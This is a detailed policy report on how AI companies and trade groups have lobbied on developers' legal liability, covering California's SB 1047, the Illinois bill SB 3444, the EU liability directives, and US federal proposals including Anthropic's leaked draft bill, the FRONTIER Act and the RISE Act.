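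### Product liability in general, or only catastrophes?

The Illinois bill, SB 3444, concerned only catastrophic harm, so it would not normally have affected the cases people have brought against OpenAI, such as the suit over a teenager's overdose death that Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) mentions. It could have affected such a case only if a court accepted the argument about adding up separate incidents.

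The June 2026 request for preemption is also limited to frontier safety, by which OpenAI means risks such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. The company wants states to keep making laws on other subjects, such as youth protection. Consistent with this, OpenAI (2026) told California's governor in an August letter that it "strongly supports" SB 1119, a bill on children's safety with companion chatbots. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that the company backed three other state AI bills at about the same time.

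Only the 2025 submission might have reached product liability in general, and only on its less likely reading.

| Date | What OpenAI asked for or backed | Addressee | Harms affected | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | "Liability protections", including preemption of state rules on frontier model security | White House | Probably frontier risks; possibly all injuries | Its 2026 proposal drops the phrase but keeps preemption |
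| April 2026 | SB 3444, with immunity unless the developer acted intentionally or recklessly | Illinois Senate | Catastrophes only | Disowned the immunity in May |
| June 2026 | Preemption of state frontier-safety laws, without "blanket safe harbors" | Public proposal aimed at Congress | Frontier risks; effect on injury suits depends on the wording | Repeated the call for a national standard in July |

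OpenAI had a chance to oppose general product liability in Illinois. In the same session, Senator Rachel Ventura introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which sets rules for suing AI developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. At the April hearing, a representative of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, argued against treating AI as a product. Cutinello does not report OpenAI making that argument.

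## What have Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI asked for on liability?

Anthropic has asked governments to keep AI developers liable for harm, and in 2024 it proposed making that liability more explicit. Google and Meta have argued that a developer should not be liable for what other people do with its model. Microsoft and xAI have been much less definite in public. Trade groups with several labs as members have attacked developer liability more strongly, but their letters are poor evidence of what any one member wants.

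### Letters about one bill

California's SB 1047 offers the best comparison, because several labs wrote to state officials about it in the summer of 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill was aimed at developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required each developer to write a safety and security protocol, a plan for testing its models and preventing mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued developers, but the bill would not have given private citizens a right to sue, according to GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California’s AI Regulations*.

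Meta objected to liability most directly. In June 2024 Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote to Wiener that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they are not equipped to prevent, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). He also complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

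Meta had a particular reason to worry about liability because it lets anyone download and modify its Llama models, and it can't monitor their use or switch them off. According to CalMatters (2024), Meta argued that developers would release fewer open models if they feared being held responsible for every use. This lack of control after release is a real difficulty, but it is also a reason to test open models more carefully beforehand, since the developer can't recall them.

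Google registered its position on the bill as "oppose unless amended", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. CalMatters quotes Google's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Neither article quotes Google on liability, so they show that it opposed the bill but not that it asked for anything about lawsuits.

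OpenAI did not mention liability in its August 21 letter to Wiener opposing SB 1047 (OpenAI, 2024). In the letter, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon argued that the federal government should handle national security risks and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Seven months later, however, OpenAI complained to the White House about "state-based liability regimes" and used SB 1047 as its example.

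CalMatters reports that Microsoft sent legislators a long letter but does not quote it. Microsoft described itself as officially neutral, according to The Nation (2024). Elon Musk of xAI wrote in August that California should probably pass the bill. He did not discuss its liability terms, so his post shows only that they did not stop him from supporting it.

None of these companies was asking for immunity from existing law. Without SB 1047, Californians could still bring negligence claims, and Wiener himself said that developers would probably face liability for such disasters anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models (Office of the Governor of California, 2024).

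### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's appropriations committee, on July 23. It declined to support the bill as written but promised to support it if legislators made all the changes the company proposed.

At that point, the bill allowed the state to seek large penalties from a developer with an inadequate safety plan even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic called this "pre-harm enforcement" and wanted to limit it to developers that failed to write, publish or implement a plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. Under its proposal, the state would not decide what went into the plan. Anthropic argued that AI safety was too new for officials to know which measures worked, and that applying its own plan to a first product had exposed many ambiguities.

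Anthropic proposed a clause making the plan's quality "a factor in determining whether the developer exercised 'reasonable care'" if a catastrophe occurred. If the plan fell short of best practices and the shortfall materially contributed to the catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had deliberately caused the harm.

Anthropic defended this by contrasting AI developers with laptop makers. It argued that if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, courts would rightly not blame the laptop's maker, which had no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse, so Anthropic thought the developer had a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. Opponents compared models to engines or cars that somebody else had modified.

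Each comparison fits some models. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. A lab that releases a model for download can only train it to refuse, and users may be able to undo that training. Anthropic sells access to models it runs itself, while Meta was giving its models away, so each company's view of liability suited its business.

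Anthropic also asked for the definition of critical harm to exclude military and intelligence operations in line with US national security objectives, so that a company would not be liable for "authorized government use of force". It argued that the federal government, not a state, should decide how AI is used in war. The exclusion would have narrowed developers' liability under the bill.

### Would the proposal have raised or lowered a lab's exposure?

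Anthropic's version of the bill would have made a lab less likely to pay penalties when nothing had gone wrong than the July version would have. A lab with a weak plan would probably have paid more after a catastrophe than under ordinary negligence law, and a lab with a strong plan slightly less.

In the earlier example of the nerve agent attack, the lab had tested its safeguards only in English. The July bill might have let the attorney general sue over that gap before the attack. Anthropic's version would have made the state wait until after the attack, provided the lab had published its plan, followed it and described it honestly.

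After the attack, however, lawyers for the state could point out that other labs tested in 20 languages. They could argue that this lab's plan fell short of best practices and that the gap let the terrorists through. The lab would find it harder to blame the terrorists alone.

If the lab had tested in 20 languages and the group succeeded anyway, the lab's plan would be good evidence that it had taken reasonable care. But because the plan would be only "a factor", a court could still find the lab careless for another reason, such as ignoring a warning from its own staff. The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed differs mainly in that it accepted a plan of almost any quality.

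The clause would also have changed the law less than it first appears, because lawyers in negligence cases already use a company's own policies and industry custom as evidence. Anthropic described its version of the bill as mostly a way of "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law". That version would have strengthened the law by stating expressly that a developer can share the blame for another person's attack, which a judge might otherwise doubt.

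A lab's total legal costs could have fallen even though its liability for catastrophes rose. As an invented example, suppose a weak plan gave a lab a 50% chance of a $10 million penalty under the July bill, for an average cost of $5 million. Anthropic's changes would remove that cost. If the weak plan also created a one-in-a-thousand chance of the nerve agent attack, with $850 million in claims, the average cost to the lab would be at most $850,000. Managers who thought the attack impossible would expect no cost from it.

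Anthropic saw this as an advantage, because people who doubted catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against it "at their own peril". But much of the peril would fall on the public, and a company bankrupted by a disaster cannot pay all its victims. The labs would also largely set the best practices, so if all of them wrote thin plans, it would be hard to prove that any one of them fell short.

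Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's changes and rejected others. On August 21, the day OpenAI wrote to Wiener, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he added that the company was not certain. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) listed the link between liability and the quality of a lab's plan among the bill's main benefits, but still disliked the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred. It also named "strengthening liability for catastrophes", private regulators and insurance rules as possible ways to give labs a stronger incentive than public disapproval.

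| Developer | Position on SB 1047 | What it wanted on liability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support if amended; later said that benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Less enforcement before harm; the plan's quality as evidence of reasonable care; no liability for authorised military use |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Not mentioned in its letter |
| Google | Oppose unless amended | Not mentioned in CalMatters' or Transformer's accounts |
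| Meta | Registered "concerns" | No responsibility for uses it could not prevent |
| Microsoft | Neutral, according to The Nation | Not mentioned in CalMatters' account of its letter |
| xAI | Musk endorsed the bill | Not mentioned in his post |

### Anthropic's position in 2026

When OpenAI backed the Illinois bill in April 2026, Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told Fortune that good transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This overstated the bill's protection, which covered only catastrophes and left reckless developers liable. But his objection was consistent with the 2024 letters, in which a lab's plan had to be good, not just published, to help it in court.

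Anthropic set out its federal position on June 10 in a policy framework and an accompanying essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The essay's section on regulation does not mention liability. Amodei proposes mandatory outside testing, government power to block a dangerous model, security standards and prompt reporting of incidents. He compares AI models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and would like a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration.

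The essay's comparison leaves open whether a federal AI regulator's approval would protect labs from lawsuits by injured people, because US law treats some regulated products differently from others. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient sue a drug maker over an inadequate warning even though federal regulators had approved the label. A year earlier, in *Riegel*, it had blocked many suits over approved medical devices.

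In its framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that complying with federal rules should not "itself confer immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability". Under the framework, federal law would displace state law only in the functions that Congress chose to take over, such as testing models for catastrophic risks or licensing evaluators. Outside those functions, state statutes and common-law claims, including negligence, would survive, and courts would resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states.

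If Congress adopted that language, the families in the nerve agent example could argue that the lab should have tested more languages, even if a federal evaluator had passed the model. The lab could probably still use the result as evidence of care, because the framework says only that compliance should not protect a lab by "itself". The framework's wording is much clearer than OpenAI's federal proposal of the same month.

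Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked Congress not to preempt state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Preemption would benefit Anthropic commercially by sparing it some overlapping state requirements. But the company also proposed civil penalties tied to a developer's global annual revenue, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*, which would increase what a lab could owe.

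Anthropic published the framework three months before Bessent told Congress that the labs wanted a liability exemption, so Amodei's defence of tort liability in November repeated an existing company position. The public framework does not rule out a different request in private.

### Who should pay for misuse?

Google came closer to asking for liability relief in March 2025, in its reply to the White House consultation on an AI Action Plan that OpenAI also answered. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) summarises Google's reply as a call for federal leadership on copyright, export controls and development standards. In the same reply, Google also argued that whoever has the most control over a step in an AI system's life should be responsible for that step, including any liability, and that developers should not be responsible for misuse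 by customers or end users.

This principle is sensible in many cases. If a bank buys access to a model and uses it to reject loan applicants by race, the bank knows far more than the developer about what went wrong. The principle also wouldn't always help a lab. When Google offers its own chatbot to the public, it controls the product from training to the final answer, so a user who breathes chlorine gas after following the chatbot's advice could still blame Google.

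The principle would matter most when someone uses a model to hurt other people. Under current negligence law, the victims of the nerve agent attack can at least argue that the lab should have foreseen the misuse and guarded against it. If Congress made Google's sentence a rule without exceptions, that argument would fail no matter how careless the lab had been. Anthropic's 2024 proposal would have had nearly the opposite effect, because it recognised a duty to prevent catastrophic misuse.

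Much would also depend on what counts as misuse. OpenAI has blamed a teenager's suicide on his misuse of ChatGPT, and a broad definition could cover that case as well as a terrorist attack. Google did not define misuse in a way that would settle such cases. It offered the principle as advice for any government that imposes specific legal duties on high-risk AI, and did not draft a clause or endorse a bill. It is therefore fair to say that Google asked the White House to limit developers' responsibility for misuse, but not that it asked for immunity from product liability.

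Meta had made a similar argument about SB 1047, though only against new liability. Both companies later joined OpenAI in pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). As with OpenAI's request for preemption, the effect on injury suits would depend on the wording of the preemption law.

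Musk supported SB 1047 and Microsoft was neutral on it, but their positions on one state bill don't show what xAI or Microsoft would want from Congress on liability.

### What the trade groups asked for

Trade groups were blunter than most of the labs. In March 2024, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) argued that liability should ultimately rest with the user who intended the harm. In its August *Floor Alert* to legislators (CalChamber, 2024), the coalition complained of "untenable liability risks" and compared SB 1047 to a law holding an engine's designer "automatically liable" for whatever others built with it.

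The engine comparison was misleading. The same alert criticizes the bill for requiring "reasonable care", and a developer that only has to take reasonable care is not automatically liable. The coalition had a better point about models that other companies modify. If someone trained a model further on data about nerve agents, the original developer might have had no practical way to prevent the result. Wiener had already amended the bill to clarify when the original developer stopped being responsible for a modified model.

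The Software and Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association raised a different objection in their letter requesting a veto, published by SIIA (2024). They argued that the "specter of legal liability" could not make developers guarantee safety, because nobody had reliable standards for measuring the risks. Anthropic also believed that the science was immature, but it concluded that because officials could not yet write good rules, they should leave the methods to the labs and hold them responsible for the results.

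Several other groups wanted the law to focus on people who misuse AI. A joint letter published by NetChoice (2024) objected that SB 1047 "regulates model development instead of misuse". Chamber of Progress (2024) opposed making developers liable after the fact for what third parties did. The AI Alliance, which Meta helped launch, wanted to limit developers' obligations to what they could control (*A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*).

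Like Meta, most of these groups were trying to stop a new form of liability. CalChamber's argument would also narrow existing liability if a legislature adopted it as a general rule, because negligence law sometimes holds a careless company partly responsible for a crime it should have foreseen. In a February 2025 policy guide, published after the veto, CalChamber (2025) again criticised the "significant liability risks" that the bill would have imposed for other people's misuse.

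### Can a member be held to its group's position?

Transformer found that every major AI company was either lobbying against SB 1047 or belonged to a group that was, but it cautioned that members do not necessarily support all of a group's positions. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill, according to The Nation. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, signed a letter telling the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

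A group's argument is easier to attribute to a company that has made the same argument in its own name. Meta helped launch the AI Alliance and also wrote to Wiener about developers' responsibility for other people's uses, so it is reasonable to infer that Meta shares the alliance's argument. Google helps fund Chamber of Progress, as Tech Policy Press reports, and took a similar view of misuse in its own reply to the White House a year after the group's letter. This is evidence that Google agrees with the general principle, but not that anyone at Google approved the letter.

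A company's signature is better evidence of its position than its funding of a trade group, and its own letter is better still. Companies pay trade groups to work on many subjects at once. Apple and Amazon also fund Chamber of Progress, and attributing each of the group's letters to every funder would assign companies positions they had never considered.

Donations to political committees are even weaker evidence of a specific request. Meta reportedly put tens of millions of dollars into each of two such committees in 2025. Another, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million and had the support of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. These committees try to elect candidates who share their general view of AI regulation, so a donation is evidence of the kind of legislator a donor prefers, but not that the donor wants a particular liability provision. An executive's personal donation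 is also not a donation by the company.

### The two European directives

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over harm caused by AI. Claimants would still have had to show that somebody was at fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had led to the AI system's harmful output, unless the company disproved the connection. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

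The withdrawal left claimants with the same national laws as before, without the help that the directive would have offered. It did not give AI companies immunity, and it is not evidence that any particular lab had asked for the directive to be withdrawn.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, goes much further than American law. It imposes strict liability and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If a system's technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026.

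In Europe, the user who breathed chlorine gas would therefore not first have to prove that software can be a product. The company could not avoid the directive by calling its chatbot a service, because the directive covers software that customers use over the internet. It might still argue, as it could in the United States, that the answer about drains was only information, which the directive does not treat as a product.

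The best-documented European lobbying by these companies concerned the AI Act, a separate law under which public authorities enforce safety rules. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that rates AI companies on safety, describes some of it in *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025). Google wanted to shift the obligations down the value chain to companies that apply general-purpose models, while Meta sought exemptions for open-source systems. The institute found no public information about lobbying by Anthropic on the Act.

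Google later made a similar argument to the White House about misuse, but here it was arguing about who must follow safety rules, not who must compensate an injured person. The institute's record does not cover the two liability directives, so it is not evidence that Google, Meta or any other lab asked the EU to drop the AI Liability Directive or to keep software out of the revised product liability rules.

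## What do the federal bills say about developers' liability, and who asked for those clauses?

Congress can protect AI developers from lawsuits by overriding the state laws that people sue under, even in a bill that never mentions liability. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, and the FRONTIER Act in the House would both override some state rules on catastrophic AI risks, but neither would clearly stop injured people from suing for compensation. Two Senate bills deal with liability directly. The RISE Act would give developers conditional immunity from some suits, and the AI LEAD Act would make them easier to sue. Anthropic is the only lab known to have drafted any of these texts.

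### How preemption can end a lawsuit

A federal law that said "No state may impose any requirement concerning the safety testing of AI models" could block lawsuits for damages without mentioning them, because a jury's verdict can count as a state requirement, as it did in *Riegel*. If a court read this law the same way, and the law gave the families in the nerve agent example no claim of their own, they would lose $850 million in claims.

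Four questions help a reader work out what a bill would do to such a suit.

1. Which state laws does it displace? The exact noun matters. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued an engine maker after a boat propeller killed his wife. The Supreme Court let him proceed, partly because the federal boating statute displaced only a state "law or regulation". The Court read those words as leaving out the common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case. A ban on state "requirements" is more dangerous for plaintiffs.

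2. Does it save common-law claims? A savings clause helps plaintiffs but can fail. The federal car safety statute stated that meeting a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. Even so, in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a car with no driver's airbag, because regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of safety devices. A lab could make the same argument if federal rules let it choose among safeguards.

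3. Does it create a private right of action? Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill, which the Senate passed in January, that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who knowingly made them. Without a clause like that, only the government can enforce a federal statute, and it keeps any penalties.

4. Is compliance a defence? A statute can make compliance a complete defence, a presumption in the company's favour or just one piece of evidence. A complete defence is only as good for the public as the federal standard behind it. In its commentary on OpenAI's June blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the proposed audits and severe-risk evaluations rely on methods that do not yet exist.

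### What Anthropic's draft would displace

Politico published the draft on October 16, 2026. In *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, Rijo (2026) notes that the word "Anthropic" does not appear in its 37 pages and treats it as unverified. But a company spokesperson has since said that the draft "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, confirmed that the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices.

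The draft is therefore strong evidence of what Anthropic asked for, although the text was unfinished. Rijo describes an empty findings section, a choice of three titles, and penalty amounts in brackets or left blank. The last edit was on September 29.

The draft would make the Commerce Department the regulator of the most powerful models. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 computational operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. It also has a revenue test of $500 million. The biggest labs would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and pay outside evaluators to grade their models every 180 days.

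In return, states could no longer impose their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation. They would keep their laws on children, privacy, consumer protection and the ways companies use AI. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also includes civil-rights laws among those states would keep.

The draft would strip California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 of their force, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Anthropic had helped negotiate SB 315, which the governor signed less than three months before the draft's last edit. But injured people mostly do not sue under such laws. State attorneys general enforce SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and neither law lets the victim of an AI disaster sue for compensation. The families in the nerve agent example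 would rely on negligence and product liability instead.

According to Anthropic, those claims would survive. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply in which Cimino wrote that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability" and favours state powers where its wording is ambiguous. Neither Rijo nor Hashim describes a clause that would make compliance a defence. Such a clause would have contradicted the June framework, in which Anthropic rejected immunity for companies that merely follow federal rules.

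Before passing anything like this, Congress would still need to check that it preserves wrongful-death suits. Cimino refers to common law, but in Illinois, as in almost every state, the right to sue over a death comes from a statute. The draft probably would not displace such a statute, because it is not a rule about safety disclosure, incident reporting or evaluation. Explicitly preserving state "common law and statutory claims for damages" would remove the doubt.

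Cimino also defended preemption as a common feature of federal law, citing nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a jury could award punitive damages under state law over plutonium contamination, although the federal government alone regulates nuclear safety. In *Riegel*, by contrast, federal approval of a medical device blocked the patient's suit. If the draft preserves common-law claims, as Cimino says, it resembles the nuclear example.

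### Blocking a model and paying for harm

Most coverage of the draft concerned its two thresholds for blocking a model, which have nothing to do with compensation. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

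An outside evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. To stop the model, the department would then have to petition the federal district court in Washington, DC, and prove its own case there. According to Hashim, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. The first order could suspend the model for 45 days.

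No other federal agency could suspend a model, and neither could a state legislature or state court if its reason was catastrophic risk. This part of the draft limits what a court can do to a lab, so it is easy to confuse with protection from liability. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, asks whether a company should write "the first draft of its own liability test", but the test covers when a government may stop a model, not when a company must pay for harm.

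In the nerve agent example, suppose the Illinois attorney general learns before the attack that the safeguards fail in other languages. Under current law, she could ask a state court to suspend the model, although she might well lose. The draft would remove that option and leave the matter to the Commerce Department. After the attack, the families could still sue the lab for $850 million. They could also sue if the attack had injured only ten people, because the threshold of 50 applies only to blocking orders. The draft would change nothing for the user who breathed chlorine gas.

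A lab might still value protection from blocking orders more than protection from damages. If a model earned $100 million a day, to use an invented figure, a 45-day suspension would cost the lab $4.5 billion in revenue, more than five times what it would owe the families. The limit on state courts is therefore serious legal relief, but it only protects labs from having their models blocked. Calling it a liability exemption would wrongly imply that victims could not sue.

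### The dispute over the draft

Critics mainly objected that the draft would make dangerous models harder to stop. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the judge would have to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. Hashim reports Calvin's conclusion that the bill "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get a court order restricting frontier models. Calvin is probably right about state courts, which would lose a power they may now have. He is less certain to be right about federal courts, because the draft would give the Commerce Department an explicit procedure it now lacks.

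Hashim, the journalist who broke the news of OpenAI's Illinois reversal, also criticised the draft's provisions for outside evaluators, because evaluators could certify themselves and nobody would set standards for their work. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could not raise the standards later, so if the evaluations proved useless, only Congress could fix them, and the states would already have lost their own powers. Hashim credited the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on lab security and the risks of automating AI research.

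These complaints also matter indirectly for injured people. A lab could show a jury a generous grade from its evaluator as evidence of care, even if compliance was not formally a defence. The families would then need their own expert to explain why the evaluation was poor.

Although Anthropic campaigns for AI regulation, Hashim thinks it wrote the bill to protect itself from a capricious government. It had a recent reason to worry. In June, the Trump administration put export controls on the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a public explanation, and Anthropic then blocked all users' access to them, according to the Cato Institute. Cimino said the draft would not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. That is hard to reconcile with the ban on suspension by any other agency, unless the ban covers only direct orders and not export rules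 with the same effect.

Cimino answered the criticism over the weekend after the leak. He conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it to make clear that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He said the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency but also to guard against abuse of the blocking power. He said the thresholds came straight from California law and do "not absolve companies of liability", and he welcomed further discussion of them.

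Mowshowitz considered this inadequate. Cimino had compared the blocking procedure to emergency powers over workplace safety and chemicals, but Mowshowitz argued that those powers deal with ordinary dangers, whereas an AI disaster might be permanent. He wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it in court afterwards. He also rejected Cimino's claim that Anthropic accepted preemption only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, because he did not think the draft contained one. In the passages where he answered Cimino on preemption, blocking and thresholds, Mowshowitz complained about weak regulation and did not accuse Anthropic of trying to abolish damages claims.

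Amodei gave his own account on December 7. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, and that the team went beyond its task by producing a complete document. Amodei said he had not read the document, and he called its wording on preemption too broad. A Chinese translation of his post in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) adds that Anthropic wants federal preemption to serve mainly as a floor, so states could pass stricter rules.

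The emphasis was different in October, just after the leak, when the spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and Cimino called it a translation of the company's ideas into legislative language. By December, the company was saying that staff should not have completed the draft. Amodei's explanation may be accurate, since chief executives do not read every document, but the company still circulated the draft in its own name.

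Anthropic should be treated the same way as OpenAI is for the Illinois bill. Each company supported a text, faced criticism and then disowned a clause, so its record should include both the request and the retreat. However, the clauses were very different. The one OpenAI disowned would have prevented victims of a catastrophe from suing a careless lab, while the one Anthropic disowned would have displaced state safety rules and, by Anthropic's account, left those suits alone.

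### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) released that draft on June 4. For three years, it would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. It expressly preserved common-law remedies. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that many of the legal risks of using AI would stay the same.

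In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. This restriction has no expiry date. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. These thresholds are the same as in Anthropic's draft and, as there, do not cap damages.

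The July bill no longer lists common-law remedies among what it preserves, but it does preserve "generally applicable laws" and other requirements that do not target AI developers. Negligence law applies to everyone, so it should qualify. The families' main argument, that the lab should have tested more languages, also falls outside the three displaced areas because it concerns the lab's own testing, not what it disclosed or whom it hired.

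A failure-to-warn claim would be more vulnerable to preemption. The families might argue that the lab should have told the public its safeguards worked only in English. The bill's definition of disclosure covers information that a developer gives to any "member of the public" about how it manages catastrophic risks. The lab could cite *Riegel* and say that a verdict requiring such a warning would impose a new disclosure obligation. The families could answer that the duty to warn is old and applies to makers of every product. The families would probably win, but Congress could avoid that litigation by restoring the June draft's words about common-law remedies.

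The bill gives injured people no new right to sue a developer. The US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in to receive reports could seek up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A very large developer that hired its evaluator 90 days late could owe $90 million, all of it to the government. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the June draft's similar penalties far exceed those in the comparable state laws, which cap the total at between $1 million and $3 million. Preemption can therefore raise a developer's total exposure when the federal replacement is stricter.

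The FRONTIER Act also contains a broad immunity clause, which protects evaluators rather than labs. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to assess how well they manage catastrophic risks. If a disaster happened anyway, the organisation would be immune from liability under both federal and state law. The only exception is for claims over death or serious injury where the claimant can show wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. An organisation that met its obligations under the Act could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

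If an evaluator carelessly overlooked the language gap in the nerve agent example, the families could not sue the evaluator for negligence, and the owner of the damaged station could not sue the evaluator at all. They could still sue the lab. The lab might even be worse off, since it would have trouble making the evaluator pay a share of the damages. A report that the FRONTIER Act "grants immunity for AI catastrophes" would be based on a real clause, but it would mislead readers unless it explained that the clause protects evaluators rather than labs.

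The bill's procedure for blocking a model is nearly the opposite of the one in Anthropic's draft. The commerce secretary could immediately suspend a model for up to 45 days without going to court first. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed, and a judge could overturn it only if it was unlawful or arbitrary. This procedure would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but that limit does not apply to state courts.

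### Who wanted federal preemption?

OpenAI, which had sought relief from state AI laws since 2025, has publicly supported combining audits and incident reports with preemption, as the FRONTIER Act does. It published a federal proposal to that effect two days before Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft. But the proposal came seven weeks before the bill, so it is not an endorsement of the bill's exact wording, and it does not show that OpenAI asked for immunity for evaluators.

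The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for large technology companies, praised the June draft and called for a national standard, according to Insurance Journal. The group's statement is weak evidence of what any one lab wanted. The White House had been pressing Congress for preemption since March, so the sponsors did not need a lab to suggest the idea.

Supporting federal regulation also doesn't necessarily mean supporting these clauses. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the draft as a whole was worse than nothing. Anthropic's December position is somewhat similar, since the company now wants federal rules mainly to set a minimum standard. Amodei promised that Anthropic would support bills that match its principles or try to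 amend those that don't, which is not an endorsement of the FRONTIER Act.

### The RISE Act: immunity in exchange for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It is much closer than the FRONTIER Act to what most people would call a liability exemption. It would give developers immunity from civil suits over a product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used the product to serve a client.

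The developer would first have to publish a model card, which describes how a model performs and where it fails, and a specification of how the model is supposed to behave. It would also have to tell professionals about known limitations and keep the documents up to date. It would lose its immunity if it engaged in reckless or wilful misconduct.

Suppose a doctor asks a model to check the dose of a heart drug. The model misplaces a decimal point, the doctor does not notice, and the patient suffers permanent harm. Under current law, the patient could sue the doctor for malpractice and try to sue the developer for a defective product. Under the RISE Act, the patient could sue only the doctor, provided the developer had published accurate documents. The user who mixed drain cleaners would keep all his claims, because no professional was involved.

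Drug law offers a partial precedent. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, drug makers can usually meet their duty to warn by warning doctors, who then decide what to tell patients. This makes sense if the professional can judge the risk, but less sense for an AI model whose errors are rare and convincing, because even a careful doctor may miss them. Drug makers also remain liable for some defects in the drug itself, while the RISE Act would protect a developer whose product was badly designed, as long as the developer disclosed the weaknesses it knew about.

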